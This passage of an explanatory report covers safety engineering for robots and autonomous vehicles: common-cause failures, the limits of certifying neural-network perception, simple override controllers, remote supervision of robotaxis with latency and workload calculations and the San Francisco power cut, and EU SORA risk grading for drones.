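| Two channels, 1% shared, tests every 10 hours | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | d, almost e |

Cutting the shared fraction to a fifth cuts the total to about a fifth, while testing ten times as often barely changes it. Shared causes dominate in this example unless they account for fewer than one failure in 10,000. Adding a third identical channel wouldn't help if the same event disables all three.

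Engineers usually estimate β, the shared fraction, from a checklist. DGUV lists dirt, overheating and short circuits as typical shared causes. For two-channel designs and tested single channels, ISO 13849 gives points for eight kinds of countermeasure, such as separate wiring and different technologies. If a design scores at least the required 65 points out of 100, the standard's simplified calculation assumes a β of 2 percent, and nobody measures it for the particular machine.

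Electrical interference is another likely shared cause of failure, because one burst of radio noise can disrupt two circuits at once. The 2023 edition offers four ways to show that a design can withstand it. IEEE objects that one of the four uses a scoring method unsupported by peer-reviewed publications or trial data.

Designers who want to improve on the simplified calculation can use the detailed formulas for one and two channels in ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2026). ISO's draft of that report lists β and the test rate among the inputs. It also warns users to check that the model's assumptions fit their system, including that parts fail at a constant rate.

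The best way to lower β is to use sensors that work on different principles. Darkness can blind a camera but not a laser scanner, which supplies its own light. A glass door may disrupt the scanner's readings but not a pressure mat's. The two sensors also need separate power supplies and processors, or one fault, such as a blown fuse, can disable both. An attack can also make both fail. Feng and colleagues note that false laser signals can impair obstacle detection, and they want designers to analyse safety and cybersecurity together, though ISO 13849 doesn't cover IT security.

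### Why learned perception is different

The failure rates above suit parts that wear out or break at random. A relay may work for years until a contact sticks, and a new relay fixes the problem. A neural network can fail without anything breaking. If it doesn't recognise a person in a dark coat against a dark door, it will probably miss that person every time, and so will the same network in every other robot. Engineers call this a systematic fault because it is present from the design onwards and only a design change removes it.

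*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) points out that the failure rates set for each safety integrity level (SIL) apply only to random hardware faults. For software, the standards instead prescribe methods such as reviews and tests, which become stricter with each level. No standard states how many errors those methods should prevent, so there is no benchmark for a new set of AI methods to match.

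Adler and Klaes also doubt that AI could meet the numerical targets if someone applied them anyway. A rarely needed SIL 4 safeguard may fail at most once in 10,000 uses, while image classifiers typically got between one in ten and one in 1,000 cases wrong. SIL 4 is an extreme comparison, since robots usually need SIL 2 or 3, and networks have improved since 2022. But a robot that people frequently approach has a harder target than those figures suggest. If workers approach the packing arm 20 times an hour and its network completely misses one approach in 1,000, it will miss one every 50 hours on average. To stay within the failure rate for PL d, the network could miss no more than one approach in 20 million, and showing this by testing would take about 60 million approaches without a miss.

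A camera takes many pictures of each approach, but these are a weak form of backup because they are so similar. They show the same person in the same coat in front of the same door, so whatever causes a network to miss the person in the first picture will probably cause it to miss them in the next nine. If misses were independent, a network that missed a person in one picture in 1,000 would almost never miss ten in a row.

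A second network has the same problem. If two networks each miss one approach in 1,000 independently, both miss the same person once in a million approaches. If 5 percent of their misses coincide, both miss one in 20,000, or about one person every 1,000 hours. The real overlap could be much higher, because two networks trained on similar pictures tend to fail on the same cases. A checklist that gives points for separate wiring is a poor measure of this overlap.

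The most detailed guidance on AI and safety functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted unchanged. It recommends making redundant networks differ in as many ways as possible, including their training data, labelling rules, development teams, hardware and sensors. It also suggests using simulation to demonstrate that the networks have no common-cause failures, which is optimistic because a simulation can only rule out shared failures in the scenes it contains. *Towards a Physical AI Safety Certification Framework* (2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, proposes that makers report β explicitly for safety channels that use machine learning. This would at least show what value they assume, but they would still need a trustworthy way to measure β.

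### A simple controller that can overrule the model

Because learned models are so hard to grade, engineers usually keep them out of the safety function. A separate, simpler controller can override the model, as a safety filter does when it caps an arm's speed. TR 5469 calls this a safety cage. If the controller is simple enough, engineers can calculate its PL in the usual way, however unpredictable the model is. The controller needs its own sensors, power supply and processor, and the model must not be able to change its settings. The controller and the model are not independent if a routine software update can overwrite both.

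A speed cap is not enough for a machine that needs time to stop. A truck that never exceeds 50 kilometres per hour can still drive into a pedestrian at 50. Its controller has to intervene while there is still room to brake, and can do so by calculating a margin:

margin = distance to the obstacle − speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

At 50 kilometres per hour, with brakes that slow it by 6 metres per second squared, the truck needs about 16 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 20 metres away, the margin is about 4 metres. A real controller would also subtract the distance the truck covers before the brakes respond. The learned model drives without restriction until the margin approaches zero, when the controller takes over and brakes. Control engineers call this kind of function a barrier function, and they can prove that the truck will stop in time under stated assumptions about the brakes and the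 road.

*Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes moving more of this checking into hardware. Programmable chips would enforce timing and authorisation rules for groups of machines such as drone swarms, and circuits close to the motors would limit thrust and movement whatever the higher-level software does. The design is still a concept, with no prototype or measurements.

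A simple controller works well when a simple instrument can measure the danger, as with speed, force, position, temperature or the distance to the nearest object. A laser scanner doesn't have to distinguish people from other objects, because the arm can stop for everything. The proof about the truck, by contrast, depends on what counts as an obstacle. If the truck brakes hard for every plastic bag, the car behind may hit it, but if it ignores everything that looks like a plastic bag, it may fail to brake for a child in a white raincoat. Telling them apart requires learned perception, so the safety function again depends on a neural network.

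Household robots face this problem constantly, because no simple sensor can tell whether a bottle contains water or bleach. Designers can make the controller stricter, but ISO and IEC warn in TR 5469 that simple limits may restrict the learned model so much that its behaviour just mimics the limiter. Designers can also restrict the surroundings, for example by keeping bleach out of the robot's reach, or they can rely on a learned model for the safety decision and try to justify doing so.

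Adler and Klaes think the justification should be a safety case (they call it an assurance case), which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its main advantage is that the makers must state their assumptions. If an infrared camera detects workers, for instance, the argument depends on their body heat showing through their clothes, so the factory may need a rule about clothing. A PL calculation would not reveal that assumption. But a safety case gives an assessor no number to check against a limit, and two assessors may disagree about whether the argument is good enough. Safety cases work better for learned perception, where a number would mean little anyway, while PLs remain better for relays, brakes and simple controllers.

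### What the standards allow

TR 5469 sorts AI by how close it comes to a safety function. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automated decisions | A network decides when a person is close enough for the arm to stop |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network looks for signs of wear in the arm's brakes |
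| B1, B2 | Used only during development, with (B1) or without (B2) automated decisions in the result | An AI tool helps engineers write the stopping software |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A planner keeps the arm away from people, so it needs to stop less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and fully separated from it | A model on another computer predicts when socks will run out |

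A second scale describes how well engineers can justify the technology. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, nobody knows which methods would be enough. At level D, the existing standards for reducing risk apply to every class, because the AI can't disable the safeguard. At every other level, TR 5469 gives no way to make Class III technology safe enough. It also allows AI to keep learning during use only at level D, so a network that decides when to stop an arm would have to stay fixed after training.

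A large vision-language-action model probably belongs in Class III today, which is a strong reason to keep it outside the safety function. A small network trained only to detect people in one well-lit factory is more likely to qualify for Class II.

The boundary between C and D is less clear. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system in which AI predicts where leaking gas will spread, to help operators understand the situation, while a conventional emergency shutdown works independently. The paper assigns the AI to level D. That is right as far as the shutdown is concerned, but an operator who trusts a wrong prediction might walk into the gas. A robot's learned model raises a similar doubt, even when the limiter is completely separate. If the model keeps sending the arm towards people, the limiter has to act more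 often, and ISO and IEC list a change in demand on the safety system as an example of level C.

TR 5469 is guidance, with no binding requirements. It notes that established safety standards don't cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. According to DGUV, the 2023 edition of ISO 13849 also has no specific requirements for AI software. BSI says general safety standards have the same gap in its description of the successor project, TS 22440, and adds that this makes it difficult for industries to adopt AI.

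TS 22440 is supposed to turn the guidance into requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a summary of the first part by the German standards body DIN, says it will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safeguards around AI, and AI tools for developing safeguards. Engineers will have to use it together with existing standards, so it won't replace PLs and SILs. The standard is not finished: the comment period on a committee draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, and the hydrogen researchers still described the standard as under development in October.

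Carmakers are further ahead than robot makers. Pavlitska et al. (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, checked whether standards address five weaknesses of neural networks, including poor performance in unfamiliar conditions, and found that ISO 26262 addresses none of them. Two newer documents, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, fill part of the gap. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics, ISO 21448 covers sensors and functions that work as designed but aren't good enough, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components. Robot makers have no equivalent set, and some aren't waiting for one. Adam White of the chipmaker Infineon told Semiconductor Engineering in *Physical AI Takes Functional Safety Cues From Automotive* that companies in Asia are building what they can and getting it out to demonstrate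 the technology.

### A certified arm

One example of PL certification is the MR-1, a robot arm from Mantis Robotics that lifts 5 kilograms and reaches 900 millimetres. The company's February 2026 press release, *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026), announced that the outside testing company SGS Fimko had certified the arm. According to the company, all 47 of the arm's safety functions are certified to PL d, compared with 17 functions in the most widely used robots. The company also says that the MR-1 detects objects around it and adjusts its speed, can move at up to 10 metres per second, and is the first fast industrial arm with such a certificate that needs no fence.

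At its top speed, the arm would cross its reach in less than a tenth of a second. Nobody could dodge it, and a blow at that speed would far exceed the contact limits for any part of the body. People near the arm therefore depend on the detection system to slow it in time. Because injuries would be serious, exposure is frequent and avoidance is almost impossible, the risk graph alone would give PL e, but the robot standard generally accepts PL d.

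PL d means that the electronics behind each function should fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. That rate doesn't cover the chance that working electronics will fail to detect a hand behind a box. That chance depends on the sensors' capabilities and where the installer puts the arm. The number of safety functions is also a poor guide, since one maker may count as three functions what another counts as one. Mantis Robotics advertises "Physical AI" as part of the product but doesn't state in its announcement whether the certified functions use a learned model. Buyers have reason to ask, because if a learned model is involved, the failure rate covers only some of the ways the arm could fail to detect a person.

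## How much safety does a remote human supervisor add?

A person can back up a robot with unreliable perception, because people can easily tell a child in a white raincoat from a plastic bag. Step 2 of the illustrative ladder therefore adds remote supervision. How much protection this gives depends on the supervisor's job, how fast they can act and how many machines they supervise at once.

Most of the evidence comes from robotaxis and driverless trucks. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work, and the replies show that "remote supervision" can mean four different jobs:

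- **Watching:** The supervisor follows the machine and looks out for problems. Zoox staff monitor the company's robotaxis, but they get involved only when a car requests help.
- **Answering:** The supervisor responds to a question from the machine or suggests a route. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that staff at the truck company Aurora can do only this.
- **Stopping:** The supervisor orders the machine to halt. Motional's reply says its staff may direct a car to stop while they assess an emergency scene.
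- **Driving:** The supervisor moves the machine directly. According to Tesla's reply, its staff may do this as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 miles per hour.

A supervisor who only answers questions can't prevent an accident that the machine fails to foresee. Remote staff at Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, usually work this way, and the company's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that they don't continuously monitor any vehicle. Giving supervisors more power creates other risks, because an intruder who takes over a supervisor's account gains the same power. Aurora's trucks don't accept remote steering or braking from anyone, so an attacker can't drive one that way.

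### Too slow for a collision

Suppose a supervisor is watching a household robot and sees a child step in front of it. The distance the robot travels before it stops is

d = v × (network delay + reaction time) + v² ÷ (2a)

where v is its speed and a is how hard it brakes. For a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, with a network delay of 0.3 seconds, a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared,

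d = 1.5 × (0.3 + 1.5) + 1.5² ÷ (2 × 2) ≈ 3.3 m

That is much too far to protect a child at arm's length. A perfect network would shorten the stopping distance by only 45 centimetres, because most of it comes from the supervisor's reaction time. A protective stop on the robot that reacts in 0.1 seconds would need about 0.7 metres. To stop within that distance under remote supervision, the robot could move at no more than about 0.37 metres per second. Under the same supervision, the delivery truck, moving at 50 kilometres per hour and braking at 6 metres per second squared, would travel about 41 metres before stopping.

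The delay of 0.3 seconds is realistic. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres, and a stop command takes two trips, one for the video to reach the supervisor and one for the command to return. The one-way delay for its staff abroad is 250 milliseconds. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, found average one-way delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and a worst case of 500 milliseconds at May Mobility. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. According to the report, nobody has established a limit for remote advice.

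Markey's office treats these differences as a serious risk. Waymo replies that its cars keep driving themselves while they wait, and that a full answer takes seconds anyway. An extra tenth of a second hardly matters when an answer takes several seconds, but the scene can change in that time, so the car must be able to reject outdated advice. All seven companies say their vehicles would reject dangerous advice.

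A case in Austin, Texas, shows the weakness of that assurance. According to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and asked remote staff whether the bus's signals were active. An agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff doesn't explain the mistake. A car asks for help mainly when its perception is uncertain, which is also when it has the least basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

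### Can a supervisor stay alert?

A supervisor has to notice a danger before they can stop the robot. People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them as time passes, and problems are rare with a reliable robot, so improving the robot can make its supervisor less dependable.

Recent experiments test a related problem, how people take back control of a car they are sitting in. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* and *Multidimensional Assessment*, both from 2025, describe simulator experiments at Delft University of Technology. Each participant took back control nine times, with 0, 10 or 20 other vehicles per kilometre and a memory task at three levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, participants compared each item with the one two places earlier. In *Adaptive Time Budgets*, the car drove at 100 kilometres per hour and alerted the driver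 7 seconds, or about 194 metres, before it would reach a collision ahead.

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) relates reaction times and the quality of each takeover to the driver's situation awareness (how well the driver understands what is happening around the car) and spare capacity (the mental effort the driver still has available). *When Context Dominates* (2026) also varies the hazard, using either an unexpected pedestrian or a crash ahead. Every participant faced both hazards under three secondary-task conditions, one of which was the same two-back memory task.

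Remote supervisors would probably do worse than these drivers. A driver in the car can feel it brake and look around, while a remote supervisor may have to work out what is happening from a video feed. The Delft alerts also came only 30 to 60 seconds after the automated drive began, which is too soon to show how attention fades over a long shift. With many robots, a supervisor would also have less time to react than the 7 seconds these drivers had. In 7 seconds, the household robot would travel more than 10 metres and the truck nearly 100.

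The companies manage fatigue differently. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility's work less than 8 hours and take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes. Tesla's typically spend 7.5 hours in active work, with two 15-minute breaks and lunch. Waymo largely avoids long watches by sending its staff short, separate requests, but it also misses whatever someone watching continuously might have noticed.

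*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that human intervention gives limited protection if people notice a problem too late, or lack the information, time or authority to act. A company can fix a lack of authority by giving its staff a stop button, but they will still have no extra time to react once a child is in front of the robot.

### How many robots per person?

A supervisor who only answers calls can look after several robots. The share of their time this takes is

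load = robots × calls per hour × hours per call

Twenty robots that each make three one-minute calls an hour create a load of

20 × 3 × (1 ÷ 60) = 1

This would occupy one supervisor completely if the calls came one after another. Real calls overlap, so some robots have to wait. The table shows what happens to the same 20 robots as they need help more often. It assumes that each working robot calls at random times, that calls vary in length but average one minute, and that a waiting robot doesn't call again.

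| Calls per working robot per hour | Load | Average wait for an answer | Robots waiting or getting help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | Under 1 minute | About 1 |
| 3 | 1 | About 3 minutes | About 3 |
| 6 | 2 | About 9 minutes | About 10 |
| 12 | 4 | About 14 minutes | About 15 |

If the robots need help twice as often as planned, half of them are out of action at any time. Sharing supervisors across a larger fleet shortens queues on ordinary days, because one group of robots often needs more help when another needs less.

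Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43. If every vehicle were in use and each request took a minute, those agents could handle at most 1.4 requests per vehicle per hour. Waymo's requests usually take less than a minute, so the actual limit should be higher. But all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles need help, so nobody outside the companies can calculate how busy their agents are.

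### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars stood waiting for answers and added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of intersections, so other drivers had to swerve around them.

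Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. The cars had few problems in the first hours. Requests surged at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

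San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure probably counts stops, not cars. It also reported that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. According to the SFCTA, one Waymo car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and other Waymo cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

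Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and warned of the risk when robotaxis lose contact with remote staff. Waymo blames the backlog and doesn't mention lost connections. Either explanation is consistent with most cars eventually driving on.

The power cut was a common-cause failure, the kind that can also disable two sensors at once. A shared pool of supervisors works because vehicles usually need help at different times, but here one event made many cars send the same request at once. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first instead of treating each one separately.

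Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. This is cheaper than employing enough staff for the worst hour of the year, but it leaves more decisions to the car. Waymo originally added the confirmation step as a precaution, so a regulator should ask for evidence that its cars cross dark junctions safely without it. A regulator should also ask any company with a remotely supervised fleet to calculate the load on its supervisors during events such as power cuts and floods, as well as on an average day.

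### What the rules require

On 28 April 2026, California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles, which California State Assembly (2026) describes as the most significant update since the state first allowed driverless testing and deployment in 2018. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says the rules set licensing, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants. Companies must also report when their vehicles become immobilised, and the state may limit a company's fleet size, locations or speeds when public safety requires it. The rules also allow autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more on the state's roads, which would include the delivery truck.

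Two other requirements limit how long emergency services have to wait. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. They must also direct their vehicles to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official request, Automotive Fleet reports. The 53-minute wait during the power cut was more than 100 times the new limit for calls.

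The US federal government has no general standard for remote assistance, according to Markey's office. Zoox said in its reply, however, that a federal exemption for its purpose-built robotaxi expressly permits remote guidance and comes with training and reporting requirements. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey had asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate the industry's remote operations.

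### Remote help inside the home

A maker of household robots could use remote staff in the same four roles. If a robot can't work out how to open an unfamiliar washing machine, for instance, an employee could look through the robot's cameras and either suggest what to press or move its arms directly. The employee would also see the laundry, the room and anyone in it.

Robotaxi companies can limit this intrusion more easily than makers of household robots can. Motional's remote staff see only the video from street-facing cameras and have no access to the cameras or microphones inside the car. Everything a household robot needs to see is inside somebody's home.

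Ingold (2026), in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*, argues that US privacy laws don't fit home robots. Illinois, for example, requires informed written consent before a company collects biometric identifiers, with damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, but the law was designed for apps and kiosks. Federal rules require a parent's consent before a company passively collects data from a child under 13, and a robot can't always tell a child's face from an adult's. The owner's consent also doesn't cover guests. These problems arise even if the robot only records, and with a remote operator, a stranger may also be watching live.

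The safest role for the supervisor is often the worst for privacy. A supervisor who watches continuously has the best chance of noticing a pan of oil on a hot stove, but one who only answers the robot's questions needs much less access. A robot that can't tell whether a bottle holds water or bleach could send a picture of just the label. Blurring people's faces would also help, but blurring whole bodies could hide a child about to walk into the robot's path.

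### What the machine must do alone

A supervisor can prevent an accident only if the time before it happens is longer than the combined wait for an answer, network delay, and time the supervisor needs to understand the situation and act. The table applies this to some hazards from earlier examples.

| Hazard | Time before harm | Can a remote supervisor prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| An arm swings towards a hand | Less than a second | No |
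| A child runs in front of the truck | A second or two | No |
| A robot tips a kettle over somebody | About a second | Only by refusing permission to lift it |
| A robot leaves oil on a hot stove | Several minutes | Yes, if someone is watching or the robot asks |
| A robot brings the wrong medicine | As long as the robot waits for approval | Yes, if the supervisor recognises the mistake |
| A truck can't get past roadworks | As long as it can wait safely | Yes |

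Remote supervisors are most useful for decisions that can wait, so a developer can make them more effective by requiring their approval before a dangerous step. This won't help if the robot requests approval so often that the supervisor grants it without checking, or if approval takes so long that the owner does the task instead.

Remote staff can also help after an accident. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB says a remote agent then called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. At that speed, with a total delay of 1.8 seconds, the car would have travelled nearly 14 metres before a remote command could start the brakes.

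The machine therefore has to detect people, brake and limit its own force without help. It must also reach a minimum-risk condition when the link fails. The robotaxi and truck companies say their vehicles can do this, usually by pulling over. Markey's office objects that this assumes a vehicle can find its way off the road without the guidance it was waiting for. The cars that stopped in San Francisco's intersections support the objection. Stopping there keeps the passengers fairly safe but can hold up an ambulance.

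A household robot needs a different plan for each task in case it loses contact with its remote supervisor. If this happens while it is carrying a hot pan, it should put the pan down somewhere stable and turn off the stove, and a humanoid should do this before it sits down. The robot should also ignore commands that arrive too late, as May Mobility's vehicles already do. Otherwise, it could obey an old instruction to move forward after a child has walked up to it.

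Before a robot with remote supervision works near people, an assessor should cut its connection without warning at the worst moments, such as while it is lifting a load or crossing a doorway. The assessor should keep the connection cut for as long as a power failure might last. If the robot becomes dangerous during this test, adding a second supervisor won't solve the problem.

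## How do drone rules match requirements to possible harm?

When a drone loses its connection or a motor fails, the harm depends largely on what is below it. A 3-metre drone that falls on an empty field may damage only itself, but one that falls on a suburb could kill somebody. European drone rules, which are already in use, therefore grade the flight as well as the aircraft and require stronger proof of safety where more people are at risk.

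### Three categories of flight

Regulation (EU) 2019/947 divides drone flights into three categories:

- **Open:** The flight poses little risk, for instance because the drone is light and its pilot keeps it in sight. The operator doesn't need permission in advance.
- **Specific:** The flight goes beyond the limits of the open category, for instance because the drone leaves its pilot's sight. The operator usually needs an authorisation from the national aviation authority.
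- **Certified:** The drone carries people, or dangerous goods that pose a high risk to others, or the flight is too risky for the specific category.

Most of the grading happens in the specific category. Some flights in this category fit a scenario that regulators have already assessed. For the rest, operators can use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, includes the current European version, SORA 2.5, in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

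SORA starts from a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, which EASA chose so that drones would be no more dangerous to bystanders than crewed aircraft. Collisions with crewed aircraft should be rarer than one per 10 million flight hours, or one per billion where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. EASA considers the target equivalent in all three categories. The same target applies over a city as over a forest, so an operator has to do more to keep a flight over a city safe.

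### Counting the people below

The operator first describes the flight and marks out the area where the drone could come down, including a buffer around the planned route. The drone's size, its top speed and the highest population density in that area then determine the ground risk class:

| People per km² | Up to 1 m, 25 m/s | Up to 3 m, 35 m/s | Up to 8 m, 75 m/s | Up to 20 m, 120 m/s | Up to 40 m, 200 m/s |
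|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people involved in the flight | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA | Outside SORA | Outside SORA |

The speed used is the highest the drone can reach on command, so flying slowly doesn't lower the class at this stage. EASA describes areas with fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre as suburban, and gives large farm parcels as an example of areas with fewer than 5 people per square kilometre. A 3-metre drone is therefore in class 6 over a suburb and class 3 over large farm parcels.

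Each class represents roughly ten times the risk of the one below. A simplified calculation shows why:

expected deaths per hour = losses of control per hour × people per m² × area a crash would affect in m²

EASA assumes that a crash of a 3-metre drone affects 65 square metres and that most impacts are fatal. At 5,000 people per square kilometre, or 0.005 per square metre, that area contains 0.325 people on average. To stay below one death per million hours, the drone may lose control only once in about 325,000 hours. At 5 people per square kilometre, once in about 325 hours meets the same limit. The class drops by one for each tenfold decrease in density, so this thousandfold decrease lowers it by three.

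The illustrative ladder would put both flights at Step 3, because the drone could kill somebody in either place. SORA also considers how likely a crash is to hit anyone. This doesn't require an accident record for a new drone, because population density can be read from a map and used to calculate how reliable the drone must be. Where regulators can count the people at risk in advance, likelihood and severity together are a better basis for requirements than severity alone.

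### Credit for reducing the risk

The operator may next lower the ground risk class by taking measures to protect people:

| Measure | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Fly where most people are indoors | 1, or 2 with limits on flying times and evidence that even more people are inside |
| Restrict flights to places and times with fewer people | 1 or 2 |
| Watch the ground and steer around people | 1 |
| Make a crash less harmful, for instance with a parachute | 1 or 2 |

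Lowering the risk class by one generally requires a measure that cuts the risk by about 90 percent. The credit for shelter relies on research showing that people spend at most about a tenth of their time outdoors. This credit also requires a drone that won't break through a roof, and EASA generally expects that drones under 25 kilograms won't. An operator can't combine the larger shelter credit with the credit for flying where and when fewer people are present, because that would count the same absent people twice.

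These credits conflict with the rule proposed earlier for robots, that safeguards which can fail should not lower a machine's grade. A parachute can fail to open. The calculation assumes that it prevents a death in nine of ten otherwise fatal crashes. If it did so in only half of them, expected deaths would be five times as high.

EASA limits this danger by requiring evidence for the credit. No single failure may both make the drone lose control and weaken the parachute's protection. For a reduction of two classes, any parachute must open automatically, and EASA must verify the design. These conditions make the credit defensible, but a regulator has to check that they are met as carefully as it checks the drone.

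### From risk to proof

The air risk class, from a to d, describes how often the drone is likely to meet crewed aircraft. It depends on height, nearby airports, air traffic control and whether the land below is urban or rural. Class a is for airspace that crewed aircraft hardly ever use. The operator can lower the class by avoiding busy places and times. Keeping the drone in sight also lowers it by one, though never to a. A drone that flies out of sight in classes b to d needs a way to detect and avoid other aircraft, and the requirements get stricter from b to d.

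The two risks together determine the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI. Like a performance level or a safety integrity level, it sets how dependable the safeguards must be.

| SAIL | Final ground risk class | Air risk class |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1 or 2 | a |
| II | 3 | b |
| III | 4 | – |
| IV | 5 | c |
| V | 6 | – |
| VI | 7 | d |

A flight gets the higher of the levels set by its ground risk and its air risk. For example, a flight in ground risk class 3 and air risk class d is at SAIL VI, although a crash would probably hit nobody on the ground. This worst-score rule suits cases where either risk alone can kill someone. A flight with a final ground risk class above 7 moves into the certified category.

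The SAIL then determines whether the operator must meet each of 17 safety objectives at low, medium or high robustness. The objectives include maintenance, crew training, a reliable radio link and safe recovery from human error. Robustness depends on how much a measure reduces the risk and how strong the evidence for that reduction is, and the lower of the two ratings counts. An excellent maintenance programme with weak evidence therefore has low robustness.

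The general rules for proof are:

- **Low:** The operator or designer declares that it meets the objective. It must have any necessary evidence, which the authority may ask to see later.
- **Medium:** The declaration refers to the evidence. The applicant also submits the evidence, unless it followed a method that EASA has published.
- **High:** The authority, or a body it designates, checks the evidence before it authorises the flight.

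The table shows how many of the 17 objectives fall under each requirement. Its last column shows what the designer needs for the drone itself.

| SAIL | No proof required | Low | Medium | High | Proof that the design is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 | Designer's statement |
| II | 6 | 10 | 1 | 0 | Designer's statement |
| III | 1 | 6 | 9 | 1 | Designer's statement |
| IV | 0 | 0 | 13 | 4 | Verification report from EASA |
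| V | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 | Type certificate from EASA |
| VI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | Type certificate from EASA |

Outside checks begin at a lower SAIL for the operator than for the drone. At SAIL II, the operator describes its procedures and responsibilities in a manual. At SAIL III, the authority or a body it designates audits the operator before the first flight, and from SAIL IV the operator needs a certificate or equivalent approval.

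### One drone in six places

The next table applies the official values to the 3-metre drone, assuming that the drone weighs less than 25 kilograms and that the air risk class is b everywhere.

| Flight | Final ground risk class | SAIL | Proof of design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty farmland | 3 | II | Designer's statement |
| Suburb, no reductions | 6 | V | Type certificate |
| Suburb, with credit for shelter | 5 | IV | EASA report |
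| Suburb, with shelter and a parachute worth one class | 4 | III | Designer's statement |
| Suburban site closed to everyone not involved | 1 | II | Designer's statement |
| Dense outdoor crowd, no reductions | 8 | None | Certified category |

The drone is the same in the first two rows, but the number of objectives that need high robustness rises from none to 15. So the class is a property of the operation. A manufacturer can design a drone to meet the requirements of a chosen level, but it can't sell a "SAIL II drone" that is suitable for every SAIL II flight and no others.

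The assumption about air risk affects the SAIL in only some rows. Air risk class c would leave the second flight at SAIL V but raise the fourth from III to IV, so the drone's designer would need a report from EASA for the fourth flight.

The drone could also fly out of its permitted area, so SORA requires its operator to assess the ground it could reach in three minutes at top speed, which for this drone is up to 6.3 kilometres away. The rules for keeping a drone inside its area are strictest at low SAILs, because SORA allows those drones to lose control more often. If 50,000 people attended a concert within a kilometre of the farmland flight, its operator would need high-robustness containment, verified by EASA. The SAIL V flight would need only low-robustness containment.

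### How well the scheme works

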